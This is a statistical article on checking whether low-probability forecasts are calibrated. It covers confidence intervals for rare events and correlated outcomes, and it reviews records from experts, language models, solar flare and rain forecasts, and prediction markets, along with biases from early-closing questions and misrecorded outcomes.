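
The Wald interval can fail badly even in large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a 95% Wald interval contains a true frequency of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The coverage drops because, at 592 cases, the interval for a record with exactly one event ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of records are of this kind.

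Two better intervals ask which true frequencies could plausibly have produced the record. The Wilson interval contains every p for which the observed frequency is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies. Its limits are

(o + z²/2n ± z × √(o(1 − o)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. With no events, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which for 200 forecasts is 3.84/203.84, or 1.9%. NIST's *Confidence intervals* points out another advantage, that the lower limit can never be negative.

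The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the p at which the observed number of events, or fewer, would have a 2.5% chance. For no events in 200 forecasts, solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.025 gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The lower limit is the p at which the observed number or more would have a 2.5% chance.

| Events in 200 forecasts | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
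|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% to 4.7% | 1.1% to 5.7% | 0.8% to 5.7% |

With one event, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both include 1% and 2%, so an analyst cannot tell whether the 1% forecast is calibrated or half the true rate. With five events, the Wilson interval just excludes 1% and the Clopper–Pearson interval just includes it. An analyst should treat that result as borderline rather than pick the interval that gives the preferred answer.

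The Clopper–Pearson interval is conservative, since it contains the true frequency at least 95% of the time and often more. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, found that it needs about 40% more data for the same precision. It takes about 3,300 cases to estimate a frequency of about 1% to within 0.4 percentage points, against 2,500 for the Wilson interval, which they judged the best overall. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer and find little difference among the better intervals for larger samples.

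### Forecasts that succeed or fail together

All of these calculations assume independent events. Suppose that the 200 forecasts of 1% concern 20 storms, with ten towns in the path of each, and that each storm floods either all ten of its towns or none. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the expected number of floods is still two, but the record contains only 20 independent outcomes. There is an 82% chance that no town floods (0.99^20) and an 18% chance that at least ten do, which puts the observed frequency at 5% or more. If the 200 events were independent, ten or more floods would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such records.

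The same problem arises when many forecasts concern one election or one technology. A polling error can make the forecasts for many districts wrong at once, and a single breakthrough can settle twenty questions.

Usually the outcomes are only partly linked. If the forecasts come in groups of m and the correlation between outcomes in the same group is r, statisticians approximate the effective number of independent forecasts as

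n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the forecasts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 200 forecasts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and distinguishing a 2% event rate from a 1% rate takes about 1,500 forecasts instead of 800.

Ordinary bands ignore correlation between cases. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2020) warn that their bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases, which may not hold in practice. In *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) studied forecasts of wind speed and wind power, which tend to change little from one hour to the next. They showed that even perfectly reliable forecasts stray further from the diagonal when successive outcomes are correlated. Their consistency bars allow for that correlation and, in simulations, contained the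 results of reliable forecasts much more dependably than bars that assume independence. They accept that independence may be a reasonable assumption for yes-or-no events if the forecasts in a bin are few and scattered over the period.

When the groups are known, a cluster bootstrap is a simple way to account for dependence within them. The analyst draws whole groups at random with replacement and recalculates the calibration curve from their forecasts. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the curve depends on which storms or elections happened to be in the record. Drawing individual forecasts instead would treat ten towns hit by one storm as ten separate pieces of evidence.

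*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, used this method on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. The data included 1,875,570 daily prices from 188,509 yes-or-no markets, or about ten prices per market. All the prices in a market share the same outcome, and several markets often belong to one event. Resampling whole events gave much wider confidence intervals than the usual method. The main finding, that prices were too moderate, still held, with an overall calibration slope of 1.112. But when prices were grouped by the time left until the outcome, the miscalibration in two of the groups was no longer statistically significant.

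The cluster bootstrap can fail for rare events. If none of the 20 storms caused a flood, every resampled record also has no floods, and the interval shrinks to 0%, as the Wald interval does. Counting each storm as one observation is safer. The Wilson upper limit is 16% for no events in 20, compared with 1.9% for no events in 200.

### Testing many bins

A calibration plot often has ten bins, and readers tend to look at the worst one. If every forecast is calibrated and the analyst tests each bin at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reporting only the worst bin and its 5% test therefore greatly overstates the evidence of miscalibration.

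One fix is to divide the 5% significance level among the ten bins and test each at 0.5%. A bin of 200 forecasts of 1% would then need at least seven events, an observed frequency of 3.5%, to be significant. Another is to choose a single bin before seeing the outcomes, such as forecasts below 2%. The analyst then runs only one test and needs no correction.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, common in medical statistics, combines all the bins into one test. Its result can depend on the choice of bins, and in large samples it rejects nearly every model, even those good enough to use. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) instead constructs a confidence band that contains the whole true calibration curve with at least 95% probability, if the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

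Their method calculates Clopper–Pearson limits for every run of consecutive forecasts. Because the true curve never falls, an upper limit for a run also applies to all lower forecasts, and a lower limit applies to all higher ones. At each forecast, the band uses the tightest limits. Some runs would look unusual by chance, so the method divides the 5% error among all the limits. With 1,000 different forecast values there are 1,001,000 limits, so each one needs a very high confidence level. This is why the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, although it is narrower near 0% and 100% than in the middle.

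For a model that predicts low birth weight, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejected calibration, but the confidence band for the calibration curve contained the diagonal everywhere. The band was tight around the diagonal for predictions below 10%, which matter most for this use, so any error in those predictions must be small. The test result alone would not have shown this.

### Checks for extreme events

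Many rare events are extremes of a measured quantity, such as more than 15 mm of rain in a day. A full probability distribution for the rainfall implies a probability for every threshold. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, developed two checks for the extreme end of such forecasts.

The occurrence check compares how many days exceeded the threshold with how many the forecasts implied:

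occurrence ratio = number of days above the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

The ratio of observed to forecast exceedances should be close to 1, and a ratio well above 1 means the forecasts underestimated the extremes. The severity check uses only days above the threshold and tests whether the excess was as large as the forecast implied. Suppose a forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 10 mm and a 0.5% chance of more than 15 mm, and 15 mm fell. Given that the rain exceeded 10 mm, the forecast implied a 75% chance of 15 mm or less, since 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Over many such days, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

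A forecaster who always states half the true probability of each extreme amount fails the occurrence check, with an occurrence ratio of 2, but passes the severity check, because halving both 2% and 0.5% leaves their ratio unchanged.

Allen and colleagues tested one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. They corrected the European Centre's ensemble forecasts with either a logistic distribution or a generalized extreme value distribution, which gives more weight to very large amounts. Both corrections greatly improved overall calibration, and the logistic version's average score was about 1% better. But its tail was too thin, so its probabilities of extreme rain were badly wrong. Choosing between the two by overall calibration and average score alone would have meant using the forecasts that were worse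 for heavy rain.

They used a binomial test for the occurrence ratio at 5, 10 and 15 mm. The p-value is the chance of a discrepancy at least this large if the forecasts were calibrated. At 10 and 15 mm, it was practically zero for every method except the extreme value version, whose p-values were 0.59 at 5 mm, 0.13 at 10 mm and 0.04 at 15 mm. The 0.04 is weak evidence of a problem because it is the smallest of three results and the test assumes independent cases, although one weather system can bring heavy rain to many of the 112 stations on the same day.

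## Do real forecasts underestimate low probabilities?

Forecasters' low probabilities can be much too low or much too high, depending on who is forecasting and often on what they stand to lose by being wrong. Political experts and language models have tended to give unlikely events too small a chance. Prices on betting and prediction markets usually overstate the chance of unlikely events, and so do some rain forecasts for the public. Official solar flare forecasts are about right at low probabilities.

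### Experts, grant-makers and language models

The best-known evidence that people underestimate low probabilities comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Nate Silver's summary in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events that experts said had no chance of happening did happen, and about 25% of the events they called certain did not. Even if the experts used "no chance" loosely and meant 5%, the events happened three times as often as they said.

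Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has published a record of its staff's predictions. Of 2,850, 743 had come due and had a clear outcome. Predictions below 10% averaged 6%, but 12% of them came true. Those from 10% to 20% also came true more often than predicted. Neither gap is conclusive by itself. The lowest bin holds at least 40 predictions, but by the formula in the previous section, it takes about 120 to reliably detect a doubling from 6% to 12%.

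At the other end of the plot, predictions above 70% came true too rarely, which also suggests that the forecasts were too extreme. A straight line fitted to the ten points has a slope between 0.77 and 0.996, with 95% confidence, whereas perfect calibration would give 1. The fit weights all ten points equally, although the one above 90% is based on only 8 predictions. The staff's forecasts were probably somewhat too extreme, but the low-probability predictions alone are weak evidence of this.

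The gaps are larger for language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Every question closed after the models' training data ended. The instructions told the models to be calibrated and to give both a yes-or-no answer and the probability that the answer was "yes".

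Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. Seven of them (19.4%) happened, when about two would be expected. If the forecasts were calibrated and the events independent, seven or more would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, made 38 such forecasts, averaging 4.7%, and 26% of the events happened. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B made 73, averaging 3.9%, and 36% of the events happened, which is not far below the 40% base rate of all the questions.

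Some models gave their confidence in their yes-or-no answer instead of the probability that the event would happen. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave only one probability below 50%, yet 65% of its answers were right. Only 40% of the events happened, so if it had answered "yes" whenever its number was above 50%, only about 40% of its answers would have been right. It must therefore have answered "no" on many questions and given its confidence in "no". The same comparison shows that the answer and the number conflict on at least 14% of the questions for Qwen3-235B, but on only about 3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

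This confusion mainly affects the high bins, where a stated 95% may mean "almost certainly not". It matters much less below 10%, because a model would rarely choose an answer and then report less than 10% confidence in it. The low-end gaps are therefore probably real, but they come from 300 questions that closed within 46 days and from models released in 2025, so they may not hold for newer models.

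### Solar flares

Solar flares are bursts of radiation that can disrupt radio and radar. Scientists classify them by peak X-ray brightness into classes that include C, M and X, each ten times as bright as the one before. The US Space Weather Prediction Center gives the probability of at least one M-class flare, and of at least one X-class flare, for each of the next three days. Its forecasters start with the historical flare rates for the types of sunspot groups currently on the Sun, then adjust them using their judgment.

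*Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, by Camporeale and Berger (2025), covers 9,828 days of forecasts. The center uses only a fixed list of probabilities (1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and so on for M-class flares), so the calibration plot needs no bins. The M-class forecasts for the next day were well calibrated over the whole range. For three days ahead, the high forecasts were too high, and a forecast of 80% was followed by a flare only 60% of the time.

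X-class flares occurred on 254 of the days. The forecasts for them were generally too high, mainly when they were above 20%. The center put the chance for the next day at 50% or more on roughly 50 days, and an X-class flare occurred the next day in 39% of those cases.

The UK's forecasts had a similar fault. From January 2014 to July 2016, flares happened less often than forecast when the stated probability was above about 30%, according to *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017).

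Automated systems vary more. Leka, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II. Benchmarks, Metrics and Performance Results*, compared systems from around the world over the 731 days of 2016 and 2017. For flares of class M or above, the probabilities from MCSTAT, a system at Trinity College Dublin, were too high. Dimitriadis and colleagues also found MCSTAT's probabilities too high on the 431 days for which all the systems they compared had a forecast. MAG4W, from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, gave probabilities that were too low. Several other systems gave probabilities that were too high in some bins and too low in others.

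These results rest on only 26 days with a flare of class M or above. Leka and colleagues also counted every missing forecast as 0%, to penalize systems that skipped days. A flare on a skipped day therefore raised the observed frequency in the lowest bin, even though the system had made no forecast.

Scores for yes-or-no forecasts can wrongly suggest that low probabilities are too low. Camporeale and Berger call the X-class forecasts "systematically under-confident" because of such a score. They counted every forecast at or above a cut-off as a "yes" and looked for the cut-off that maximized the share of flare days with a "yes" minus the share of quiet days with a "yes". For X-class flares, the best cut-off was only 5%.

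But a calibrated forecaster would get the same result. Let r be the base rate and p the true probability of a flare on a given day. Counting that day as a "yes" raises the expected share of flare days counted as "yes" by an amount proportional to p/r, and the share of quiet days counted as "yes" by an amount proportional to (1 − p)/(1 − r). The gain exceeds the loss whenever p is greater than r, so the best cut-off is the base rate. X-class flares occurred on 2.6% of days, and the lowest value above 2.6% on the center's list is 5%. M-class flares occurred on 20.6% of days, and the best cut-off for the next-day forecasts was 20%.

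A similar problem affects the finding by Leka and colleagues that most systems underforecast the larger flares. The finding comes partly from comparing the number of forecasts of 50% or more with the number of flare days. When flares occur on 3.6% of days, even calibrated forecasts seldom reach 50%, so there will nearly always be fewer of these forecasts than flare days.

### Rain forecasts that lean toward rain

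Commercial forecasts are known to overstate the chance of rain, a tendency called "wet bias". *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 14 months of the US television company's forecasts for 42 locations. They overstated the chance of rain, especially from April to September. Forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated at probabilities between 40% and 90%, but not below 30%.

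Silver reports that it rained about 5% of the time when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, and about 20% of the time when the National Weather Service, the government forecaster, did.

The usual explanation is that people who get soaked after a forecast with a low chance of rain blame the forecaster, while people who carry an umbrella on a dry day rarely complain. A company that depends on its audience therefore has a reason to raise its low probabilities, and The Weather Channel acknowledged this bias to Silver.

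Raising the numbers does not protect the audience, though. Someone who minds getting wet ten times as much as carrying an umbrella should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If it rains on only 5 of 100 days with a 20% forecast, this person will carry the umbrella on all 100, which is twice as bad for them as getting wet on 5.

### Betting and prediction markets

Bettors usually pay too much for longshots, which are unlikely to win, and too little for favourites. Researchers call this the favourite–longshot bias and first found it in horse racing. Forecasts based on these prices are therefore too moderate, with low probabilities too high and high ones too low.

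Prediction markets have the same tendency. On Kalshi, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents corresponds to a probability of 5%, and the other side of the trade is a "no" contract bought for 95 cents. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, with up to 11 daily prices for each. Counting both sides gives 313,972 prices, of which 106,209 were between 1 and 10 cents. Buyers at those prices lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees.

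Buyers can lose money because of fees or because the price is too high, and only the second is a calibration error. During this period Kalshi charged a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Only "takers", who accept offers that "makers" have posted, paid it. Apart from rounding, the fee is never more than 7% of the price, so a taker who bought perfectly calibrated contracts would lose at most about 6.5% on average. Losses beyond the fees come from prices that are too high.

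Bürgi and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time. The buyer loses 40% on average before fees, and a fee of about a third of a cent raises a taker's average loss to 44%.

Their regression of profit before fees on price measures the calibration error directly. For the 156,986 "yes" prices, the fitted line is

average profit in cents = −1.736 + 0.034 × price in cents

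Contracts priced at 5 cents lose about 1.6 cents on average, nearly a third of their price, so they win 3.4% of the time. The win rate is 8.6% at 10 cents, about 50% at 50 cents, and 96.5% at 95 cents. The line cannot be right for the cheapest contracts, since at 1 cent it implies a win rate below zero.

The fitted line is different for some subjects. For entertainment contracts, the average profit on "yes" is negative at every price, so buyers overpaid for "yes" in general, not just for longshots.

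Makers lost less than takers, with an average return per contract of −9.6% compared with −31.5%. Takers also bought 56.5% of the contracts priced at 10 cents or less. Bürgi and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly people believe in their bets. Those with the most extreme beliefs accept a poor price at once because they don't want to risk missing the trade, while others post an offer and wait.

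This sorting alone would not explain why makers also lose money on cheap contracts. The model therefore assumes that traders slightly overestimate low probabilities, and it then reproduces the returns well. The good fit does not prove that the assumption is right, since the authors added it to explain these losses.

The bias persists even where a lot of money is at stake and professional traders might be expected to remove it. The slope of the line was 0.032 in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts, against 0.045 in the least traded fifth. The bias may be shrinking, as the slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025. Bürgi and colleagues also cite earlier research that found no such bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange.

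On InTrade, another early exchange, longshots were overpriced only when the outcome was still far off. The interest that traders give up while they wait could explain this. Suppose a "yes" contract on an event with a 1% chance costs 3 cents a year before it settles. Someone who buys "no" for 97 cents can expect to get 99 cents back, a return of about 2%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trade isn't worth making, so the price can stay at 3 cents.

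### Politics, weather and play money

The size of the bias varies with the subject and the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, a larger exchange that runs on a blockchain. Le calculated the calibration slope for six subjects and nine time horizons on Kalshi. The slope is above 1 when prices are too moderate.

Politics stood out, with slopes from 0.93 to 1.83, all but one of them well above 1. The slope was 1.83 from two days to a month before the outcome. At that slope, events priced at 70 cents happen about 83% of the time, and events priced at 10 cents happen only about 2% of the time. Polymarket's political prices were also too moderate, with an average slope of 1.31, compared with 1.112 for all subjects in the Princeton thesis on Polymarket.

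Le suggests that committed supporters on both sides place large bets that partly cancel, which keeps the price near 50%. On Kalshi, large trades in political contracts had a higher slope (1.74) than single-contract trades (1.19), but the difference was not statistically significant on Polymarket, so the evidence is mixed. Many political contracts also depend on the same few elections. For example, the Electoral College contracts, which had some of the highest slopes, essentially concern one presidential election.

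Weather contracts had the opposite error in the last 48 hours before the outcome. Their slopes were between 0.69 and 0.97, so the prices were too extreme. With a slope of 0.69, events priced at 10 cents happen about 18% of the time. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather forecasts and push prices further than the base rate justifies.

This appears to conflict with Bürgi and colleagues, who found that cheap weather contracts on Kalshi win too rarely for their price. The results may differ because Le leaves out trades below 5 cents or above 95 cents, while Bürgi and colleagues include them, and most prices in their data are close to 0 or 100 cents. So a price of 2 cents could be too high while a price of 10 cents is too low. The slope also captures only part of the error, because Le's correction ignores the calibration intercept, which measures a lean towards "yes" or "no".

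Polymarket's lowest prices are harder to judge. A tally of 7,661 settled markets from April 2026 compares the outcomes with the middle of each price range instead of the average price, and the middle is a poor guide at the low end. The tally's most striking gap, for prices between 65% and 75%, is based on 29 markets, 28 of which ended in "yes".

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, prices tend to overestimate the probability of "yes". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, found that prices were too high on average by about 8 percentage points three days after a market opened, about 6 points halfway through, and about 1 point three days before the end.

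That result has two weaknesses. The analysis left out markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, but no one could have known which markets those would be when the prices were set. Markets that end within days often do so because the event has happened, so leaving them out removes "yes" outcomes and makes the remaining prices look too high. The author withdrew the post after a reader pointed this out. The data also included 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which ended in "yes". People who bet on their friends' resolutions, or their own, may be more hopeful than other forecasters.

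### Forecasting websites

People who forecast without betting also tend to expect too many events. One dataset from PredictionBook, a public website where anyone can record predictions, contains 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions. Among users with at least 25 predictions, events forecast at 30% happened about 27% of the time when the forecast was made less than a year ahead, about 17% at one to three years, and about 15% beyond five years. These percentages come from straight lines fitted to half of the data. The lines corrected the other half only roughly, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

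Community forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site with stricter rules for settling questions, have a similar pattern. In a set of 798 questions, forecasts made less than a year ahead were well calibrated. At longer range, events happened less often than forecast, even though long-range questions that resolve early mostly resolve "yes". The forecasts were also too close to 50%, as forecasts combined from many people tend to be.

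One possible cause is the form of the questions. Most ask whether something will happen, and a specific event is easy to imagine once someone has described it. Forecasters who know little about a subject may also start from 50%, although fewer than half of the events asked about happen. As of late 2019, only 29% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes".

Individual forecasters on PredictionBook were also too extreme, particularly those with little experience. For the 615 people who made a single prediction, the Brier score would have been best if each forecast had moved 48% of the way towards 50%. For the 76 people with more than 100 predictions, the best shift was 6% of the way.

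That difference does not show that practice helps. People who forecast badly may give up sooner, and frequent users were no less extreme in their last 50 predictions than in their first 50. The measure is also weak evidence about low probabilities, because most of the error was at high probabilities. When the least active users gave events a probability of 80% to 90%, only 50% to 60% of those events happened.

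### The records compared

The table lists the main results at the low end.

| Record | Sample | Result | Low probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political experts (Tetlock) | 284 experts | About 15% of "no chance" events happened | Too low |
| Open Philanthropy staff | 743 predictions, all bins | Average forecast 6%, 12% happened | Probably too low |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nel) | 36 forecasts below 10% | Average forecast 5.4%, 19.4% happened | Too low |
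| Qwen3-235B (Nel) | 73 forecasts below 10% | Average forecast 3.9%, 35.6% happened | Too low |
| US M-class flares, next day (Camporeale and Berger) | 9,828 days | Close to the diagonal throughout | About right |
| US X-class flares (Camporeale and Berger) | 9,828 days, 254 with a flare | Too high, mainly above 20% | Somewhat too high |
| The Weather Channel, rain (Silver) | US forecasts of 20% | About 5% happened | Too high |
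| Kalshi, all subjects (Bürgi and colleagues) | 106,209 prices of 1–10 cents | Buyers lost over 60%, mostly not from fees | Too high |
| Kalshi, politics (Le) | 4.9 million trades | Slopes of 0.93 to 1.83 | Mostly too high |
| Kalshi, weather, last 48 hours (Le) | Part of 4.4 million trades | Slopes of 0.69 to 0.97 | Too low above 5 cents |
| PredictionBook, 1–3 years ahead | 7,081 predictions | Forecast 30%, about 17% happened | Too high |

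A forecaster's errors on likely events are a poor guide to their errors on unlikely ones. People's forecasts are often both too extreme and biased towards "yes". Both mistakes push high probabilities up, so the errors add. At low probabilities, being too extreme pushes the forecast down while the bias towards "yes" pushes it up, so the errors partly cancel.

A forecaster can overestimate 30% probabilities while underestimating 1% probabilities. For example, a calibration slope of 0.8 means the forecasts are too extreme, and an intercept of −0.5 means they lean towards "yes". With these values, the calibration formula implies that events forecast at 90% happen 78% of the time, and events forecast at 30% happen 24% of the time. Forecasts of about 7.6% are exactly right. Below that point, the extremeness has a larger effect than the lean towards "yes", so events forecast at 1% happen 1.5% of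 the time.

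## How can the record make sound forecasts look too low?

A low-probability bin can lie above the diagonal even when every forecast in it gave the correct probability. Chance can cause such a gap in a small record, but the gap shrinks as forecasts accumulate. If the record over-represents events that happened, the gap remains however large the record grows.

### Questions that close early

Suppose a question written in January 2021 is about whether a certain volcano will erupt by the end of 2030. If the volcano erupts in 2024, the question closes that year as a "yes". If it never erupts, the question can't close as a "no" until the end of 2030. An analyst who collects all the closed questions like this at the end of 2025 will therefore include only volcanoes that erupted.

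If each event in 1,000 questions of this kind has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and a perfect forecaster gives that probability. After five years, about 49 of the events have happened, and only those questions have closed. Suppose the record also includes 1,000 older questions of the same kind whose ten years are over, with 96 "yes" and 904 "no" outcomes. It then has 1,049 closed questions, of which 145, or 13.8%, ended in "yes", although 9.6% was the correct forecast for every question.

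The same calculation for other yearly chances gives:

| Chance per year | Correct ten-year forecast | Observed frequency among closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| 7% | 52% | 63% |
| 20% | 89% | 94% |

The curve lies above the diagonal everywhere, as it would for a forecaster whose probabilities are too low. The relative error is largest for the rarest events.

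*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrated the effect with a simulated forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event. The simulation had 100,000 independent events, each with its own distribution of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. Lehmann drew the calibration plot at ten points in time, each time as if data collection had stopped then. The forecasts looked too low at every point except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

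Lehmann then looked for the same error in 435,259 forecasts from Metaculus on 2,018 events whose outcomes were known in August 2024. Of these events, 35 had a deadline after that month. One question was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including the 35 events raised the observed frequency at the same forecast probability by an average of 1.47 percentage points. Even 35 events can matter because they all count as "yes". If 30% of the other 1,983 events happened, adding the 35 lifts the share to 31.2%. The 1.47 points are averaged over the whole plot, so they do not show how large the error is at 1% or 5%.

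Earthquake forecasts have the same problem over a longer period. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had put the chance of one above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. The forecasts seem too low if judged only by the earthquakes so far, but forecasts for areas that haven't had one can't be scored until 2038.

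The simplest remedy is to keep only questions whose scheduled date has passed. In the example, this removes the 49 early "yes" outcomes and leaves 96 out of 1,000, which matches the forecast. According to Lehmann, Metaculus already adjusts for early closings in its public track record. The remedy requires the original deadline, which some sites do not keep. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that Manifold overwrites it when a market closes early.

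When waiting is impractical, Lehmann suggests assuming that the yearly risk is constant. A 30-year probability of 10% then becomes 1 − 0.9^(11/30), or 3.8%, for the 11 years to 2019. An analyst can add up these smaller probabilities for all the areas and compare the total with the number of areas that had a large earthquake. Asking forecasters for a separate probability for each year avoids this assumption.

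*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* made a similar comparison. Of 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had closed, six of them earlier than predicted. Questions whose events happen early close first, so this result alone is not strong evidence that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The author therefore checked, across all 41 questions, how many the forecasters had expected to close by the time of the analysis.

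Some questions can close early only as a "no", and these make forecasts look too high. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A "yes" was impossible before 2026, so a record compiled in 2025 could contain only a "no".

Early closings can also hide forecasts that are too high. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, kept only Metaculus questions whose outcome was certain to be known by August 2024. They compared events with a fixed date, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Fixed-date events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the others. The difference remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's own forecasts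 on the two kinds of question.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the difference to impatience. Forecasters who are right about an early event get their points sooner, so they have a reason to overstate its probability. As evidence, they cite questions that can resolve early only as "no", where the forecasts are too low instead of too high. But people who expect change sooner than it comes would make the same errors.

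The size of the gap is also evidence that impatience isn't the only cause. In Hoga and Lehmann's model, the odds an impatient forecaster states are the odds they believe, multiplied by how much more they value an early reward than a later one. Someone who believes 17.1% and says 25% must value an early reward at least 1.6 times as much as a later one. Half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead, and few people are that impatient over four months.

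Sorting questions by how long they took to close brings back the original error, even if every deadline has passed. All the ten-year questions above that closed within a year ended in "yes". Hoga and Lehmann therefore did not try to measure how the gap depends on the time until the event. Sorting by the time left until the scheduled deadline avoids this error.

### Forecasts averaged over a question's lifetime

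Some calibration plots use the average of the forecasts made while a question was open. A comment in *Prediction markets are consistently underconfident*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, uses a coin flip to explain why these averages shouldn't be expected to be calibrated. A market opens on whether a coin will land heads, and someone flips it halfway through. The price is 50% before the flip and either 100% or 0% after it, so the average is 75% if the coin lands heads and 25% if it lands tails. In such markets, events with an average of 75% always happen and events with an average of 25% never do. The averages therefore look too moderate, even though the price was right at every moment.

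With rare events, averaging each event's forecasts over time, including those made after the outcome is known, makes low forecasts look too high. If 1,000 events each have a 2% chance and the outcomes become known halfway through, the 20 that happen have an average forecast of 51%. The other 980 have an average of 1%, so no event in the 1% bin happens. A forecaster who underestimated rare events could look calibrated on such a plot.

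Averaging each question's forecasts over time makes sound forecasts look too low when questions close as soon as the event happens and the forecast otherwise drifts down. On the 1,000 older ten-year questions, a perfect forecaster starts at 9.6% and lowers the forecast as time runs out, to 4.9% after five years and 1% with a year to go. The average forecast is 4.9% for the 904 events that never happen and 7.3% for the other 96, whose questions close before the forecast has fallen as far. All 1,000 averages are below 10%, so they can fall into one bin, with a mean forecast of 5.1% even though 9.6% of the events happened.

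Sound forecasts can look too low because the plot counts every question equally, which gives too much weight to the days before an early "yes". Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same problem in scoring, with the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. If the score covered only the days until the question closed, forecasters could raise their scores by forecasting nearly 100% at first, when the question can only resolve "yes", and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore counts each day between an early closing and the scheduled one as a zero in the average.

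Metaculus also averages the scores rather than the forecasts. In the coin example, the Brier score is 0.25 before the flip and 0 after it, an average of 0.125. Scoring the average forecast of 75% or 25% would make the forecaster look twice as good, with a score of 0.0625.

The safe choice for a calibration plot is the forecast at a time fixed in advance, such as 30 days after the question opened. The halfway point between opening and closing isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on when the question closed. The halfway forecast is 8.6% for a ten-year question that ends in "yes" after two years, and 4.9% for one that runs the full ten years.

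### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Errors in recording outcomes do the most damage where events are rare. If p is the true frequency, e the share of non-events that someone records as events, and m the share of events that they miss, then

recorded frequency = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × e

With p = 1% and both error rates at 1%, the recorded frequency is 0.99% + 0.99%, or about 2%. Half of the events in the record never happened, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probability seems too low by a factor of two.

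| True frequency | Recorded frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 98.0% |

A reader would think from this pattern that the forecaster's probabilities are too extreme. Nearly all of the error at the low end comes from non-events recorded as events, because non-events are so common there. Missing 1% of the real events only lowers a frequency of 1% to 0.99%.

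Weather forecasters usually ignore errors in the observations. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, says this works if those errors are much smaller than the expected errors in the forecasts. But a 1% error rate in the record is as large as the probability in a 1% forecast.

Error rates of this size are common when software looks up the outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models write forecasting questions and later find the answers on the web. An expert checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions should have been void. They estimate an error rate of 4.9% from this check (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%).

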